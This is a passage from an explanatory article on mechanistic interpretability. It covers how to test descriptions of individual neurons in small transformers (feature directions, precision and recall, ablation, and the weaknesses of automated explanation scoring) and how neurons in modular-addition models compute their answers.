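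So a fixed description of attention is a poor substitute for all the heads of a trained model, and Gibson's choice of six suitable heads matters. A one-layer model can't form induction heads, which removes one reason the substitution gets worse. But its heads can still learn strong preferences for certain tokens, which would make their denominators less stable.

### Other current tokens and positions

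Gibson's main analysis fixes the current token as "the" and the position as the middle of GPT-2's 1,024-token window. According to the earlier post, the choice of "the" is the most likely main source of error. Most other current tokens also have steady denominators, so we could calculate a separate set of scores for each, but it is unclear how much the scores would differ. Heads 0 and 2 seem to depend most on the current token.

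An experiment by Adler and colleagues shows that GPT-2 Small's attention as a whole depends on the current token. They used their averages to predict the mean residual vector of each token type in every layer, and the predictions had an average cosine similarity of 0.907 with the true means. When they gave all current tokens the same attention pattern, the similarity fell to 0.786. The experiment covers all the heads in all twelve layers, including heads that find copies of the current token, so the effect on the six context heads alone may be smaller.

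The middle of the window is a favourable choice. In the earlier post, Gibson calculates that LayerNorm hardly disturbs the positional part near position 500 but disturbs it much more near position 1,000. At the beginning, the end-of-text token that starts each input draws a lot of attention, which weakens the context heads' effect for about the first 50 tokens.

### Models with rotary position encodings

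The method depends on separating position from content. This is easiest when the model adds a term for distance directly to the attention score, as in T5 and ALiBi, because LayerNorm then doesn't mix the two. It is hardest with rotary encodings (RoPE), which many current language models use. RoPE rotates pairs of coordinates in the query and key vectors by angles proportional to each token's position, so the score depends on content and distance together.

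With one pair of coordinates, for example, the scores of two tokens at distance m might be cos(ωm) and sin(ωm). The first token scores higher when ωm is 0°, and the second when it is 90°. No single content factor can describe such a head, because which token scores higher depends on the distance. Gibson took a preliminary look at the Pythia models, which use rotary encodings, and could not rule out this behaviour.

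*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) calls this semantic reversal and traces it to the coordinate pairs that rotate fastest. With settings like those of Llama 3, the fastest pair turns more than 5,000 times over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest makes about a hundredth of a turn. Slow pairs keep the preference between tokens stable, but they barely distinguish neighbouring positions.

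A head that summarises context doesn't much need to distinguish neighbouring positions, so it could rely on the slow pairs, as Gibson's earlier post suggests. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and Kozachinskiy, 2025) gives some support to this idea. The researchers designed tasks that depend only on position or only on token identity, and could control a model's performance by limiting the rotation speeds available to its heads. Anyone extending Gibson's method to rotary models could therefore start with heads that use mostly slow rotations.

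### What the procedure would give in a one-layer model

Gibson's scores describe only the input side of a neuron. In GPT-2 Small, eleven more layers can use the neuron's output, so its effect on the prediction is hard to determine. For example, neurons 300 and 704 both detect British English from the same words, but their output directions are opposite, a difference the scores don't capture. The earlier post suggests that they may partly cancel to keep their combined output from growing too large.

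In gelu-1l, we could also study each neuron's output by multiplying its output direction by the unembedding. If the model had a neuron like 704, we could check whether it raises the logits of tokens that complete British spellings. If it had a pair like 300 and 704, we could subtract one neuron's effect from the other's and see what remains.

In a one-layer model, we could also tell which errors matter. If a neuron is firing strongly, an error of 0.5 in its pre-activation changes the logit of token c by about 0.5 · u_c, before the final normalisation. In GPT-2 Small, later layers might average out the same error, or they might depend on the neuron's exact value.

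The first step would be to check whether any of gelu-1l's eight heads are broad by computing their positional kernels, which nobody has published. There may be none, because a one-layer model has few heads and may need them for other work, such as completing split names. If several are broad, one table per neuron, with a score for each token in the vocabulary, could replace their separate tables. A fifth of the training data was Python, so it would make sense to take one set of denominators from web text and another from code. The rest of the pre-activation would come from the bias, the current-token table and the remaining heads. Heads that attend to only a few tokens would still need separate analysis.

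## How can a description of a neuron be tested?

Suppose an analyst believes that a neuron in gelu-1l detects base64 text. The analyst can test this by working out from the model's internals which direction in x_mid should signal base64, and comparing that direction with w_in. This is Nanda's second problem. The analyst can also test it without using the weights, by comparing where the neuron fires with where base64 occurs and measuring how much worse the model predicts without the neuron.

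### Comparing the input direction with a feature

To find the direction f that signals a feature, we can run the model on text with and without the feature and subtract the average vectors:

f = mean(x_mid | feature present) − mean(x_mid | feature absent)

We can also build f from the weights. Let P(s) be the frequency of token s in base64 and Q(s) its frequency in other text. The current tokens then contribute d = Σ_s (P(s) − Q(s)) e_s. If the heads attend evenly within one kind of text, they contribute the same difference after multiplication by their OV matrices, so

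f ≈ (I + Σ_h W_OV,h) d

where I is the identity matrix. In the small model, with both base64 fragments equally common and both English words equally common, d is (1, 1, 0.5) and f is (2, 2, 1). The neuron's input direction is (1, 1, 0), so the cosine between the two is 0.94. It falls short of 1 because "Q9" has a third coordinate that "Zx" lacks, and the neuron ignores it.

The choice of comparison text affects f. Base64 often occurs in web addresses, so if the comparison text contains no web addresses, f will partly point towards web addresses in general. For a real model, we should also use the effective input direction, with LayerNorm's gain merged into it.

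The cosine of f with the neuron's input direction can be compared with the cosine of f with each of the other 2,047 input directions. If fifty neurons match f better than the one under study, the description probably belongs to some of those instead. This is a better comparison than one with random directions, because features and input directions aren't random. A cosine of 0.3 would be far above the 0.04 or so typical of two random directions in 511 dimensions, but many other neurons might still match f better.

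### Why a good detector can point elsewhere

Even a neuron that detects its feature perfectly well can have a cosine well below 1. Take a residual stream with two coordinates, and a feature that adds 1 to the first coordinate, so f = (1, 0). Everything else in the stream is noise for this purpose. The noise has variance 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.9 between them:

Σ = [1, 0.9; 0.9, 1]

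The second coordinate carries no information about the feature, but it does carry information about the noise in the first. If we subtract 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first, the feature still adds 1, while the variance of the noise drops from 1 to 0.19. In general, the linear detector with the best ratio of signal to noise is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ f

which here gives (1, −0.9). Its cosine with the feature is 1/√1.81, or 0.74. If the noise follows a bell curve and the threshold lies halfway between the two averages, this detector is wrong 13% of the time. A detector that points exactly along the feature is wrong 31% of the time.

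The distinction comes from the analysis of brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) calls the direction in which a signal appears its activation pattern and the weights that extract the signal a filter. In one example, two experimental conditions differ only in the first of two channels, but the best classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation between its output and the condition from 0.83 to 0.92. Someone who assumed that the larger weight marked the signal would pick the wrong channel.

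They also derive how to recover the pattern from a filter. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to Σ_x w, where Σ_x is the covariance of the data. For a neuron, Σ_x w_in is the covariance of each coordinate of x_mid with the neuron's pre-activation, which we can estimate by running the model on ordinary text. The filter and pattern point in the same direction if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which we can't expect of a residual stream.

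Replacing one cosine with the other, so that Σ_x w_in is compared with f, corrects the error in the example but introduces another. The table below assumes that the feature is rare, so Σ_x is nearly the same as Σ. Separation is the signal divided by the standard deviation of the noise, w · f / √(wᵀ Σ w).

| Input direction | Cosine with f | Cosine of its pattern with f | Separation | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
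| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.74 | 1 | 31% |
| (1, −0.9) | 0.74 | 1 | 2.29 | 13% |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 50% |

The neuron in the last row doesn't respond to the feature, but its pattern has a cosine of 0.67 with f. Multiplying by the covariance pulls every direction towards those in which the stream varies most, so the patterns of unrelated neurons can look alike. Separation avoids both problems. We can compare a neuron's separation with the best possible value, √(fᵀ Σ⁻¹ f), and with the values for other neurons.

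A neuron may also fall short of the best separation because training adjusts all the neurons together to lower the loss. Several neurons may detect a feature together, or one may respond only to the clearest cases.

### Predicting the pre-activation

These comparisons leave out the bias, so they can't show when the neuron fires. To find that out, we need to use the description to predict z on new text. One way is to keep the entries in the neuron's tables for the tokens the description covers and replace all the others with their average. We can then combine the reduced tables with the attention weights recorded from the text to predict z at every position. If a few hundred base64 fragments predict z almost as well as the whole vocabulary does, base64 accounts for most of what the neuron responds to.

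However, a description can correlate highly with the pre-activation z and still be wrong about when the neuron fires. Suppose we describe the neuron in the small model as firing whenever the current token is a base64 fragment, and all combinations of current and previous token are equally common. The pre-activation is 0.5 or −0.5 on base64 fragments and −2.5 or −3.5 on English words, so the best prediction from our description is 0 on fragments and −3 on words. This prediction explains 90% of the variance in z, a correlation of 0.95. But with ReLU the neuron fires on only half of the fragments, because the previous token must also be a fragment.

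The description captures the large difference between fragments and words but misses the small difference that determines whether the neuron fires. A good test therefore also compares predicted with actual activations, and looks separately at positions where z is near zero.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

Most descriptions of a neuron begin with the passages on which it fires most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that such passages can suggest a clear meaning that disappears on other text. They studied BERT, an older language model that reads text in both directions, and looked for the sentences that produced the highest values in unit 221 of its last layer. On the website Quora, the top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels,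 they described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases.

To see how common this is, they had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top sets for individual units, but also in 82% of the top sets for random directions. The annotators agreed on a pattern in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections of text.

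The researchers give two main reasons. The first is that each collection covers a narrow part of the language and occupies its own region of BERT's vector space. The second is that similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The units in this study are coordinates of BERT's output vector, which don't each pass through an activation function. MLP neurons do, so they could do better than random directions, but a theme in their ten top passages would not be good evidence that they do. For gelu-1l, a simple precaution is to collect the top passages from web text and from Python code separately.

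The SoLU study also relied on top passages. An evaluator spent one or two minutes on about 20 passages per neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. The neuron passed if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of ordinary neurons and 60% of SoLU neurons passed. One evaluator, who was less willing to ignore small activations, passed only about 20% of the ordinary neurons.

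Elhage and colleagues point out that the evaluators saw hardly any text that fitted a rule but left the neuron inactive. A neuron that responds to only half of all fruit names could therefore pass as a fruit neuron. In a later caveat, they write that they had hoped a neuron with one meaning when strongly active would usually have one meaning overall. Further experiments made them less optimistic, especially about models designed to make strong activations easy to interpret.

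### Sampling the whole range

A better sample includes weak activations. We could divide the range between zero and the neuron's maximum into ten bands, draw 20 positions from each, and add a few hundred positions chosen at random. Someone who can't see the activations would then judge whether each position fits the description.

Weak activations can matter more than strong ones because they are much more common. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on one token in 10,000 and an activation of 0.5 on one token in 100. The weak activations then contribute ten times as much to the logits in total. If the strong ones occur on base64 and the weak ones on file names, calling it a "base64 neuron" covers only a small part of what it does.

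If we use a description to predict when a neuron fires, a false positive is text that fits the description but doesn't make the neuron fire, and a false negative is text that makes it fire but doesn't fit. Precision is the share of fitting text on which the neuron fires, and recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the description covers. We have to search text that fits the description to find false positives, and text on which the neuron fires to find false negatives. The top-activating passages can therefore reveal false negatives, but only among the neuron's strongest firings.

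### Writing the description as code

It is easy to judge a description in words too generously. If we can write the description as a program, we can run it on millions of tokens and count its errors. For a base64 neuron, a first attempt might be a regular expression that matches any run of at least 20 letters, digits, plus signs and slashes. It would also match the file path "usr/local/lib/python3". If the neuron doesn't fire on that path, we can tighten the expression, perhaps by requiring capital letters, and test it again on new text.

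The program may use only the text up to the current token, because the neuron has no access to what follows. It should also be tested on text in which each kind of string is as common as it is in ordinary data. If one token in 1,000 belongs to a base64 string, and the program matches all of those tokens but also one in 1,000 of the others, about half of its matches are wrong.

In a one-layer model, we can also replace the neuron with the program. Where the program finds a match, we set the activation to the neuron's average on matching text. Elsewhere, we set it to the neuron's average on other text. Suppose the model's loss is normally 3.000, rises to 3.010 when we hold the neuron at its overall average, and is 3.002 when we use the program. The program then avoids 0.008 of the 0.010 increase in loss, so it recovers 80% of the neuron's contribution.

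*N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automates writing such rules. The tool takes a passage on which a neuron fires strongly and keeps only enough earlier text for the neuron to reach half its original activation. It masks the remaining tokens one at a time to find the important ones, then uses BERT to suggest replacements for these and records how strongly the neuron fires on each variant. The result is a tree of token sequences that can predict the neuron's firing on new text.

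The test covered 50 random neurons in each layer of a six-layer SoLU model. In the first layer, which is the relevant one for a one-layer model, precision averaged 0.74 and recall 0.85. The F1 score, which combines the two and equals 1 for a perfect prediction, averaged 0.74 in the first layer and 0.42 in the last. But the rules were built from ten of each neuron's 20 top passages and tested on the other ten, and an activation counted as firing only if it exceeded half the neuron's maximum, so the rules might do much worse on weak activations.

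Exact token sequences work for "at" after "keep", but a neuron that responds to colours would need a rule for every colour. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) developed a notation that can refer to an exact string, all forms of a word, or a category such as colours, and can restrict any of these to a context such as politics. On sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, descriptions in this notation were about as accurate as ordinary sentences and shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two standard methods. However, a language model still has to decide whether a word belongs to a category, so testing these descriptions relies on some of the judgement that code would remove.

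### Changing one token at a time

Comparing a neuron's activations on two texts that differ in a single token can distinguish between explanations that both fit ordinary text. British spelling, for instance, usually occurs in texts about Britain. To find out whether a neuron responds to the spelling or the topic, we can write about London in American spelling and about Texas in British spelling. The two versions of a text should have the same number of tokens, because otherwise every token after the change shifts position and the attention heads may attend differently.

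In a one-layer model, we can predict the effect of such a change before running the model, but we need the attention scores as well as the tables. In the small model, replacing "Zx" with "the" before "Q9" switches the neuron off if attention stays equal, but not if "Q9" attends mostly to itself.

Edited text can be unlike anything in the training data, so a surprising result on one pair may be specific to that pair. It makes sense to try the same edit in many different passages.

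### Removing the neuron

The tests so far check when the neuron fires, but not whether its firing affects the model's predictions. To measure that, we ablate the neuron by replacing its activation a with an uninformative value, and record how much the loss rises. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, mean ablation sets it to its average ā, and resampling ablation sets it to a′, the activation at a random position in other text. With the final normalisation scale held fixed, the logits change by −a · u, (ā − a) · u and (a′ − a) · u respectively.

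The three can give very different answers. The next table shows the average squared change in activation for two imaginary neurons.

| Neuron | Zero | Mean | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation of 2 on 1% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.079 |
| Activation of 0.8 on half of tokens, 1.2 on the rest | 1.04 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

For the neuron that is usually off, zero and mean ablation are nearly the same. The other neuron adds almost the same vector at every position, which the MLP's constant bias vector could do instead. Zero ablation removes this constant too, so it greatly overstates the importance of the information the neuron carries. Resampling keeps the usual spread of activations but puts them at the wrong positions, so it also measures the harm of firing when the feature is absent.

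In a one-layer model, we could calculate most of the effect of ablating a neuron without an experiment. Setting the activation to zero removes what the neuron added to the correct next token's log-probability, and the output-side formula already gives this amount, apart from the neuron's effect on the final scale. Ablation tests the description by showing where the loss rises. If the neuron is mainly used to predict base64, most of the increase should be on base64 text. If most of it is on ordinary web addresses, the description leaves out the neuron's main use, even if base64 makes it fire most strongly.

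A small increase in loss doesn't show that the description is wrong, because other neurons may have the same effect. In the earlier example, two neurons each add 2 to the logit of a token that would have a probability of 0.5 without them. If that token is the correct one, removing either neuron raises the loss by 0.11, but removing both raises it by 0.68. We can test for this by ablating the neuron together with others that have similar activations and similar effects on the logits.

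### What automated explanations achieve

Doing all this by hand for 2,048 neurons would take a very long time, so researchers have tried using language models to write and score the descriptions. The best-known attempt is OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in 2023. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4 wrote each explanation after reading five top passages of 64 tokens, then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on new passages. The explanation's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. *NeuronScope* (2026) still uses this measure in its work on polysemantic neurons.

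Explanations for over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. OpenAI warned that even high-scoring explanations could fail on unfamiliar text, because they describe a correlation, not the mechanism behind it.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the neurons with scores of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted each explanation, and they searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron fired. They counted any activation above zero as firing, a low threshold that raises precision but lowers recall. The average precision was 0.64, the recall 0.50 and the F1 score 0.56. One neuron, supposedly for days of the week, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday".

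Among these neurons, a higher score from GPT-4 didn't go with a higher F1 score (the correlation was −0.1). Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can score well. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but be described as firing on "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring uses five top passages and five random ones. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the random ones does is about 0.5%, so the mistake almost never affects the score.

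Huang and colleagues also objected to the wording of the explanations. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to", and one reads "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether a question mark should count. They suggested that a programming language might be a better medium.

Their causal test gave even worse results for the explanations. They replaced the activations of groups of neurons with the values from a different prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. On most tasks, groups chosen by GPT-4's explanations had about as much effect as random groups, while groups chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. They found no task in which replacing one neuron's activation changed the answer. This test is demanding because a neuron can make an answer less likely without making another answer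 the most likely. Measuring the rise in loss would have revealed smaller effects.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found problems in the scoring. It re-examined 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, on which GPT-4's predictions have an average correlation of 0.160 with the true activations. A rule that doesn't use the explanation, and simply predicts 1 for every token in the five top passages and 0 everywhere else, reaches 0.227. GPT-4 couldn't have used this rule because it didn't know which passages were the top ones. But a description can get a similar score by identifying the top passages, even if it doesn't help find the tokens on which the neuron fires.

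A second common test is to mark some tokens in a passage and ask a language model whether they fit the explanation. For sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 Small, stored answers from language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.838, where guessing gives 0.5. Chen got 0.969 just by counting the marks, because the passages on which the feature was inactive had a different number of them. Counting works only if that number is known in advance.

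The explanations do contain some information. When Chen had Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, predict the activations of the 400 neurons, the average correlation was 0.197 when it was given the right explanations and 0.017 when the explanations were shuffled between neurons. A score on its own is weak evidence of how good an explanation is, though Chen doesn't show that published rankings of features or methods are wrong.

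Scores for individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored roughly 250 sparse autoencoder features in each of two language models, then changed one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features.

| What changed | Reliability in Pythia-160M | Reliability in Apertus-8B |
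|---|---|---|
| Random choice of activating passages | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Collection of text | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.93 |

These figures are for the same prediction test that OpenAI used. With a new random choice of passages, the ten highest-scoring features overlapped with the previous ten no more than expected by chance. The average score over all features hardly changed, so reporting only averages would hide the problem. Low reliability can also mean that the features differ little in quality, and the results might be different for neurons. Still, one score is not enough reason to pick out a neuron as well understood.

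An analyst can score a neuron's description on several random samples, compare it with descriptions of other neurons, and check how well it predicts activations within a passage as well as between passages. These checks take little effort for one neuron in a small model.

### Label, prediction or mechanism

Some descriptions of neurons have to get more right than others. A plausible label names a theme. A predictive description lets someone who has never seen the weights predict when the neuron fires and where removing it makes the model's predictions worse. A mechanistic account also derives this behaviour from the embeddings, the attention heads, the bias and the output weights. The checklist shows which tests each should pass.

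| Test | Plausible label | Predictive description | Mechanistic account |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theme covers most top passages, in each kind of text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Precision and recall are high on new text, including weak activations | | Yes | Yes |
| The description beats shuffled descriptions and simple rules | | Yes | Yes |
| It predicts the effect of changing single tokens | | Yes | Yes |
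| Ablation raises the loss mainly where the description applies | | Yes | Yes |
| A short list of token groups and heads reproduces z | | | Yes |
| The query-key weights explain where those heads attend | | | Yes |
| The neuron's logit effects explain which predictions get worse without it | | | Yes |

The list of token groups and heads has to be short, because a complete list would only restate the model's own calculation and prove nothing. The nine tables of a gelu-1l neuron have more than 430,000 entries, and together with the attention weights, biases and normalisation scales they reproduce z exactly. An account becomes useful when it replaces most of those entries with a few statements, such as "base64 fragments push the neuron towards firing and English words push it away from firing", and still predicts the activation nearly as well. How much accuracy to give up for a shorter account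 is a matter of judgement, so an analyst should report both the account's length and its remaining error.

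## Has any neuron been understood completely?

A complete account of a neuron in a one-layer transformer would need a formula for its activation on every possible input, a formula for its effect on every logit, and a limit on the error of both. The formulas must be much shorter than the model's own calculation, as in a mechanistic account, but the standard is stricter because the error limit must hold even for inputs nobody has tried.

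Researchers have come close to completely understanding individual neurons in models that do one kind of arithmetic. As of December 2026, no one appears to have done this for a neuron in a language model.

### Adding numbers on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7, the remainder when 120 is divided by 113. The input is three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and the model predicts the answer c at the equals sign. The model has a residual stream of width 128, four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons and no LayerNorm. Its training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible inputs.

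The model solves the task by turning numbers into angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle w · a, where w = 2πk/113. Adding two angles then adds the two numbers, and a sum that passes 113 automatically wraps around the circle to the right place. The model can store an angle as just its cosine and sine.

The researchers found this by taking the Fourier transform of the embedding matrix, which splits its values across the 113 numbers into waves. Only six frequencies had appreciable amplitude, and the rest of the model used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The 113 embeddings are therefore mostly combinations of ten vectors, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies.

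The same waves appear on the output side. The matrix W_U W_out contains every neuron's list of logit effects, one per column. Cosine and sine waves at the five frequencies reproduce this matrix with a leftover of less than 0.55% of its size. It combines with the neurons' activations according to the identity

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) · cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) · sin(wc)

The neurons supply the factors that contain a + b, and the output weights supply the factors that contain c. The result is largest when c is the correct answer.

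A single frequency would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer's 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990. The model adds the five waves, and only the correct answer is near the peak of all of them.

### How well the formulas fit

Nanda and colleagues then tried to describe each neuron's activation with terms such as cos(wa) and cos(wa) · cos(wb), using one frequency per neuron. For 433 of the 512 neurons, such a formula explained more than 85% of the variance in activation. These neurons also affect the logits only through waves of their own frequency. To test the formulas, the researchers replaced the real activations in the model with the formulas' values.

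| Change to the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the activations of the 433 neurons with their formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) parts of the activations | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the activations that the output waves read | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73, so the model does worse than chance without the ten directions. This is strong evidence that the researchers found the right algorithm. Four more models trained from different random starting points also used it, with three or four frequencies each.

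The improvements in the table are harder to interpret. If a simplified model has less than a quarter of the original's loss, the simplification has removed something the original model does. The formulas describe a cleaner version of the model, and 79 neurons have no satisfactory formula.

Knowing the algorithm also let the researchers follow how it formed. The model memorised its training examples early but began to answer new ones correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The researchers removed the five frequencies from the logits at earlier stages of training and found that the model relied on them more and more between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while its loss on new examples hardly changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have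 demonstrated such measurements most completely.

### One neuron from input to logits

It was still unclear how a neuron that only adds up its inputs and applies ReLU can help compute cos(w(a + b)), which requires multiplication. Attention can do part of the multiplication. In Nanda's model, each head divides its attention between a and b in proportions that depend on both numbers, and two of the heads multiply these proportions by waves of the same frequency. But Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that this account describes the MLP's inputs and outputs without explaining how the MLP turns one into the other.

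They studied transformers that add modulo 59 and whose attention they had fixed at one half for each number. The heads in such a model can't multiply, so the neurons have to. For most neurons in their main model, one frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the pre-activation, which is close to

z = r · [cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)] = 2r · cos(w(a − b)/2) · cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

Here r is the neuron's strength and φ is its phase, which determines where on the circle it responds. Its effect on the logit of c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), where the phase is twice that on the input side. Yip and colleagues found this doubling in almost every neuron. The doubling makes sense because the neuron fires most when the two input angles average −φ, so their sum is −2φ, the angle of the answer the neuron promotes most.

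As an example, we use addition modulo 12, as on a clock face, where each hour is 30°. We give one such neuron a strength of 1 and a phase of −45°. It fires most when the average of the two numbers is 1.5, and it promotes the answer 3.

| Sum | Correct answer | z | Activation | Change in the logit of 3 | Change in the correct logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 | 3 | 1.93 | 1.93 | +1.93 | +1.93 |
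| 1 + 4 | 5 | 1.22 | 1.22 | +1.22 | +0.61 |
| 2 + 5 | 7 | 0.71 | 0.71 | +0.71 | −0.35 |
| 7 + 8 | 3 | −1.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 + 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We know everything about this neuron, and it adds poorly. For 1 + 4 it favours the wrong answer, and for 2 + 5 it lowers the logit of the right one. It does not fire for 7 + 8, although the answer is 3, because the average of 7 and 8 is on the opposite side of the clock from 1.5. A neuron with a phase of 135° would fire for 7 + 8 and promote 3 as well.

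The errors largely cancel across neurons with different phases. With twelve neurons whose phases are 30° apart, the logits for 1 + 4 become 1.93 · cos(30° · (c − 5)). The correct answer, 5, gets 1.93, and 3 gets 0.97. But the inputs 0 and 6 lie opposite each other on the clock, so their contributions to z cancel in every neuron of this frequency. The model has to rely on its other frequencies for 0 + 6.

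### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

Yip and colleagues describe this cooperation as numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Each neuron of a given frequency is one rectangle. Its phase determines where the rectangle stands and how high it is, and its weights determine the width. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would become

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

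where φ runs once around the circle. The factor cos(w(a − b)/2) is the same for all neurons of the frequency, so it only scales the result.

This bounds the error for all inputs at once. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so within a rectangle, the gap between the curve and the rectangle's height is at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding up these maximum gaps requires only the phases and widths, and takes time proportional to the number of weights. Running the model on every pair of numbers takes much longer as the numbers grow. The researchers treat this saving as a measure of understanding, since checking every input would require no insight into the neurons.

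For the four frequencies in the main model, the proven limit on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70. Anything below 1 is better than assuming that the neurons contribute nothing. The actual error, found by trying all inputs, was 0.03 to 0.05. The proven limit is at least ten times higher, mainly because the proof can't account for errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancelling.

The proof also leaves out a weaker second frequency in each neuron, which turned out to matter. If the integral were the whole explanation, the logits should shrink when a and b lie nearly opposite each other on the circle. A formula with this weakness explains 86% of the variance in the logits, but one without it explains 98%. The second frequency is nearly always twice the first, and it adds a term proportional to

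−cos(w(a − b)) · cos(w(a + b − c))

When a and b are opposite, cos(w(a − b)) is −1, so this term supports the correct answer just where the main term fails. Treating the last few per cent of each neuron's variance as noise would have hidden this term.

The pattern is common but not universal. In 100 of 151 models trained with different random seeds, every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides, except neurons whose largest component was a constant. Those 100 models had 358 groups of neurons that shared a frequency, and in 82% of the groups the actual errors were all below 0.1.

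A neuron that squared its input would be easier to analyse. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived the contribution of one such neuron to the logit of c. It is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) · [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the brackets helps find the answer. The other two depend on the neuron's phase, so they cancel when the phases are balanced around the circle. If the network also uses all frequencies equally, the logits have an exact formula, with a full peak at a + b and peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5, the highest logit would be at 8, with smaller peaks at 6 and 10.

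This formula is for an idealised network without attention, but it seems to capture what matters in real ones. He and colleagues trained a similar network with ReLU to add modulo 23, then swapped the activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares or absolute values, but fell to about 4%, which is chance, with cubes or no activation function. ReLU is the sum of x/2 and |x|/2, and the x/2 parts cancel between neurons with opposite phases.

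### Do all models add in the same way?

Models that give identical answers may compute them differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) distinguishes two algorithms. In the Clock, which Nanda's team described, the model multiplies to combine the two angles. In the Pizza, it averages two points on the circle and the MLP doubles the angle of the average, as in the models with fixed attention. Networks much like Nanda's tended to learn the Pizza. Changing their width or the strength of attention could switch them abruptly from one algorithm to the other. Many ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel.

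Later work disputes that these are two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that first-layer neurons in both kinds of transformer have pre-activations close to one wave in a plus one wave in b. They view each neuron as picking out a group of roughly equivalent answers, and the network as finding the answer the groups share. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared 703 trained networks and found that models with fixed and with learned attention were nearly indistinguishable. In both, neurons fired most when a was close to b, which was supposed to distinguish the Pizza algorithm. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

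The two teams may disagree partly because they measured neurons at different points. Nanda's team fitted formulas with products of waves to activations after ReLU, while McCracken's team fitted sums of waves to pre-activations, and applying ReLU to a sum of waves creates products. This doesn't settle what the heads in Nanda's model do, because McCracken's later networks had twice as many neurons, a different modulus and much weaker weight decay, and may have learned something different.

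Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, studied Nanda's released model, which answers all 12,769 sums correctly. They fed it the waves of one frequency at a time and moved the point representing *a* slightly in every direction. An ideal Clock would turn a small circle of inputs into a circle of outputs. The real MLP stretched it into an ellipse, typically about twice as long as wide, and at some points also produced a mirror image. This reversal affected 1% to 21% of the points tested, depending on the frequency.

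These tests used inputs that fall between the 113 embeddings and never occur in normal use. The amount of distortion also had almost no relation to how clearly the correct answer won in an earlier snapshot of the model. The result shows that the ideal formula doesn't describe the neurons exactly, but it doesn't undermine the account of how the model adds.

### How close are the accounts of language neurons?

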